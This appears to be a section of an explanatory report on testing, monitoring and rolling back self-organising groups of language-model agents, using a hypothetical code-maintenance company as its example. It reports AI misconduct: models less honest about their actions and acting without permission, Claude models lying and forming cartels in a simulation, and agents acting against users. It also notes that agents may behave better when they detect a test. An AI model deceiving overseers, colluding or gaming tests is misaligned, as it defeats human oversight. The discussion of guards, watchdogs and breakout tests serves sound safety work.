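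The fifth stage is verification, in which engineers choose a method to suit each requirement. Simulations suit tests of robots with broken wheels. For measuring how long robots stand still, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest a model with a few states and the probabilities of moving between them. A language-model agent has no short list of states, so the tester can instead model maintenance jobs, which are open, claimed, under review or merged, and estimate how often a claimed job is left unfinished.

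In the sixth stage, engineers record how they expect real conditions to differ from the tests, then try the swarm in a controlled storage area where it can't obstruct the emergency services. They must be able to shut down the whole swarm at once. AERoS doesn't cover robots that learn, and the paper leaves a complete worked example to future work. Language-model agents keep changing through their memories and messages, so the maintenance company also needs a plan for after release.

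### Should the safety limits change too?

Engineers disagree about whether an adaptive system should ever adjust its own safety limits. The cautious approach is to fix the limits and let the system adapt within them. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues previously designed a neural network that worked this way in a jet engine, but in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control* they argue that fixed limits can become dangerous when conditions change.

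One of their examples concerns surge, a violent pulsation of air that can destroy an engine. The normal objectives include a 6.6% safety margin against surge and a turbine blade temperature of 813°C. To avoid a collision, the pilot needs as much thrust as possible, so the objectives change to a 1% margin and a temperature of 1,730°C. A controller that kept to the normal objectives could protect the engine but provide too little thrust to avoid the collision.

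Kurd and colleagues therefore propose that, during flight, the system assess its current and future risks, look for new limits that don't add unnecessary risk, and then enforce them. They acknowledge that this creates new hazards. A poor model of the engine would produce bad plans, conditions could change before a plan is ready, and switching to the new limits could cause a sudden spike in the controls. They also require a list of hazards that is meant to be complete. An overheated blade is unexpected in their sense because maintenance should prevent it, but engineers have already considered it. Their proposal therefore doesn't let the system act freely in situations that nobody has considered.

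In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) are more restrictive, arguing that systems able to adapt their own goals shouldn't do safety-related work in open, changing surroundings, because nobody can be sure that the new goals are appropriate. McDermid also co-wrote the engine paper, but the two positions are compatible only if choosing limits according to priorities that people set in advance doesn't count as changing goals.

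Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the AI itself as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its behaviour as it runs. A guard may itself use AI, but then a simpler guard should monitor it, and so on down to conventional software that engineers understand thoroughly. The merging program in claim 3 is a good guard because it only has to check whether a report has an answer. A guard that detects deceptive messages needs AI, so the company should rely on it less. Guards on individual agents can also miss a kind of failure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in other industries, where components that each work properly combine to cause a disaster. Some guards therefore have to monitor group totals, such as the number of broken services.

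Abbass and colleagues propose watchdogs that can also adapt, but much more cautiously than the systems they watch. The system must never break a hard constraint, while breaking a soft one only carries a penalty. A watchdog can block an action before it takes effect. It can also test the system on hypothetical situations and observe the response without letting it act. After the system learns something new, the watchdog has to test it again, because some old violations may have disappeared and new ones appeared.

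Checking an action against a list of constraints is quick, but finding the situations that lead to a violation can be computationally intractable. Abbass and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the search among a swarm of watchdogs guided by a "shepherd" agent. But this swarm would also be self-organising and would need its own safety case. Language-model agents might also detect that a question is hypothetical and answer more carefully than they would act in a real situation.

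For the maintenance company, a reasonable compromise is to let people, but never the agents, change some limits. Suppose a security hole affects 12 services. With the cap of three updates an hour, the last service stays exposed for about four hours. Before release, the company could prepare and test an emergency setting that allows 12 updates an hour while two engineers watch. Only an engineer should be able to turn it on, because if the agents could, a forged memo might be enough to remove the limit. The ban on unapproved changes to the payment system should stay in force in every setting.

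### What should trigger a new test?

Burton and McDermid warn that a safety argument can stop being valid as the system, its surroundings or society's expectations change. The company should therefore write down in advance which changes require new tests.

| Change | Why the old results may not hold | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agents may react differently to the same instructions and peers | Every scenario that has ever caused a failure, then a new random sample |
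| New tool or permission | It may offer a way round a limit | Deliberate attacks on the limits |
| Longer or shared memory | Mistakes and habits may last longer | Runs that start with a month of saved memories |
| New kind of peer | The agents may trust or misread it | Mixed groups in the proportions planned |
| New instructions | Small changes of wording can matter | Paired runs with the old and new wording |
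| More agents | They can affect one another in more ways | Runs at the new size |
| Three months without any of these | The group may have reorganised itself | Release tests on a copy of the live system |

A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Astra was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without asking permission. A company that upgraded automatically could lose the behaviour that claim 1 depends on. Training can also change how agents treat each other. Anderson reports that Claude models lied and formed cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make them resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared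 when Anthropic left the training responsible out of Opus 4.8.

Growth is easy to underestimate because the possible relationships multiply faster than the agents. A group of $n$ agents contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Growing from 30 to 80 agents raises the number of pairs from 435 to 3,160, so the group has 2.7 times as many agents but 7.3 times as many pairs. The number of possible trios rises about twentyfold, from 4,060 to 82,160. Most of these agents may never deal with one another, but the tester can't know in advance which ones will. If each agent's mistake still had a 5% chance of misleading each peer, as in the earlier example, the first mistake would directly mislead about four others instead of 1.45.

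Contact with another organisation's agents needs particular care. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the maintenance agents start negotiating repairs with a supplier's agents, the system changes from the first kind to the second. The company can then no longer stop, inspect or restore every agent involved, so it needs an agreement with the supplier on testing, shared logs and notice of changes.

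Small changes can also add up unnoticed. Suppose ten changes each raise the weekly failure rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 2% to 7%. A few dozen runs are too few to detect any one of these increases. The tester should therefore compare each new version with the one the company originally approved, as well as the previous one, and pool the results over several changes.

### Releasing gradually and going back

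Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users first. Upgrading only three agents in a self-organising group of 30 would test a mixed group, which may behave differently from 30 upgraded agents. It is better to keep the group whole, as in the pilot. The company could let 30 upgraded agents propose changes to a copy of the repository while the old group continues the real work. If the results are good, the new group can take over a few internal tools.

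OpenAI used past failures to test a new monitoring system before redeploying a model built for long tasks. It replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and those they missed were all judged low severity. This was another test on known failures, so the safeguards may do less well on new ones.

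After release, the company has to watch for drift. Every week, the tester could repeat the test of reviewers with 40 planted faults, while a separate program makes sure that none reaches customers. Suppose the reviewers missed ten a week at release but now miss 14. An alarm set at 19 misses would go off only about one week in 14. A running total is more sensitive:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - 12)$$

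Here $m_t$ is the number of misses in week $t$. When the reviewers miss ten a week, the total tends to fall back to zero. When they miss 14, it grows by about two a week, so an alarm at $S_t = 10$ goes off after five or six weeks on average. The company could track the share of approvals that come from one agent in the same way.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI assessed each paused workload individually before letting it resume. This is slower than restarting everything, but it avoids treating one repair as proof that all the workloads are safe.

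Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the new one fails. Restoring the old model and instructions isn't enough for a self-organising group, because the memories and message board still contain the new group's habits. The old agents would be reading notes from a different model, and that combination may be untested. The company should save the model version, instructions, permissions, memories and board together every day, and rehearse restoring them. It should keep the code separate, because going back a week would otherwise undo up to 16,800 jobs, including security repairs. Rollback also can't recall emails or customer data that the system has already sent or published.

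A fast stop makes rollback more likely to succeed. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own off switch.

### What developers and regulators asked for by late 2026

Published tests of groups are still rare. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds in developers' system cards: basic tests of group capabilities in the Claude Opus 5 card, and the business competition in which Claude models formed cartels. A company that rents a model therefore learns very little from the model's system card about how 30 copies will behave together.

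On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI said they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, partly because of the emergent complexity of new capabilities. The guidelines recommend keeping logs that agents can't alter and stopping training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. They explicitly exclude deployment, so they don't cover the maintenance company's decision.

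OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as one of the company's new processes as of 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring in the research stage, and more on the model's own alignment as the model gains access to real systems. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents that they should be isolated from. This tests whether a group of models can break out, but not whether a permitted group does its work safely.

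OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework has OpenAI consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and requires it to revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase risk. These triggers are sensible for a model, but a group of agents can change without further training or new integrations, simply because the agents have started to rely on one reviewer.

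By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders had also proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Eighty copies of a model have the same perplexity as one, so this measure would miss any ability the copies gain by working together.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Ordinary code maintenance probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but similar groups in recruitment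 or lending could be.

The exemption for planned changes suits a group whose acceptable states someone can describe, for example with the corridor of correct behaviour. It is less clear whether a provider can plan for roles the agents invent themselves. The rule also works best with an identifiable change to assess, but a group may reorganise over several weeks without anyone deciding to modify it.

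US medical-device law takes a similar approach. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices. The manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will test the change and what the effects could be. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

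The maintenance company could borrow this idea for its model upgrades. Its plan might allow a new version if the group passes every past failure scenario and 200 new runs show no more violations than the company has agreed to accept. But the FDA's approach depends on the manufacturer choosing a change and testing it before patients are exposed. When the agents reorganise themselves, nobody can test the change before it happens, so the plan also needs limits on live behaviour and an automatic stop.

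### Who should investigate a failure?

Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for companies to record incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. Under METR's proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded or deceived people, and whether they might have done something worse under other conditions. Investigators would then look for the cause in training and check whether the planned remedies address it.

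One reason for this is that such incidents are common. In May 2026, METR published a review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Another reason is that the developer has an interest in a reassuring explanation, and its staff may share the assumptions that led to the failure. METR also has some interest of its own, since it would be an obvious candidate to carry out such investigations.

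METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the deepest investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR had far less access in its own August investigation at OpenAI. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests quicker, narrower ones that establish the basic facts first.

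Access to the models is even more important when the group is self-organising. The transcript of the agent that broke a rule may not show why it did so, because the cause may lie in earlier messages from ten other agents. Investigators need to replay the failure with the whole group, changing messages and members as described earlier. The maintenance company should save a complete copy of the system as soon as an incident occurs and ask the model's developer to keep the same version available. It should also agree before release who outside the company may run that copy and publish what they find.
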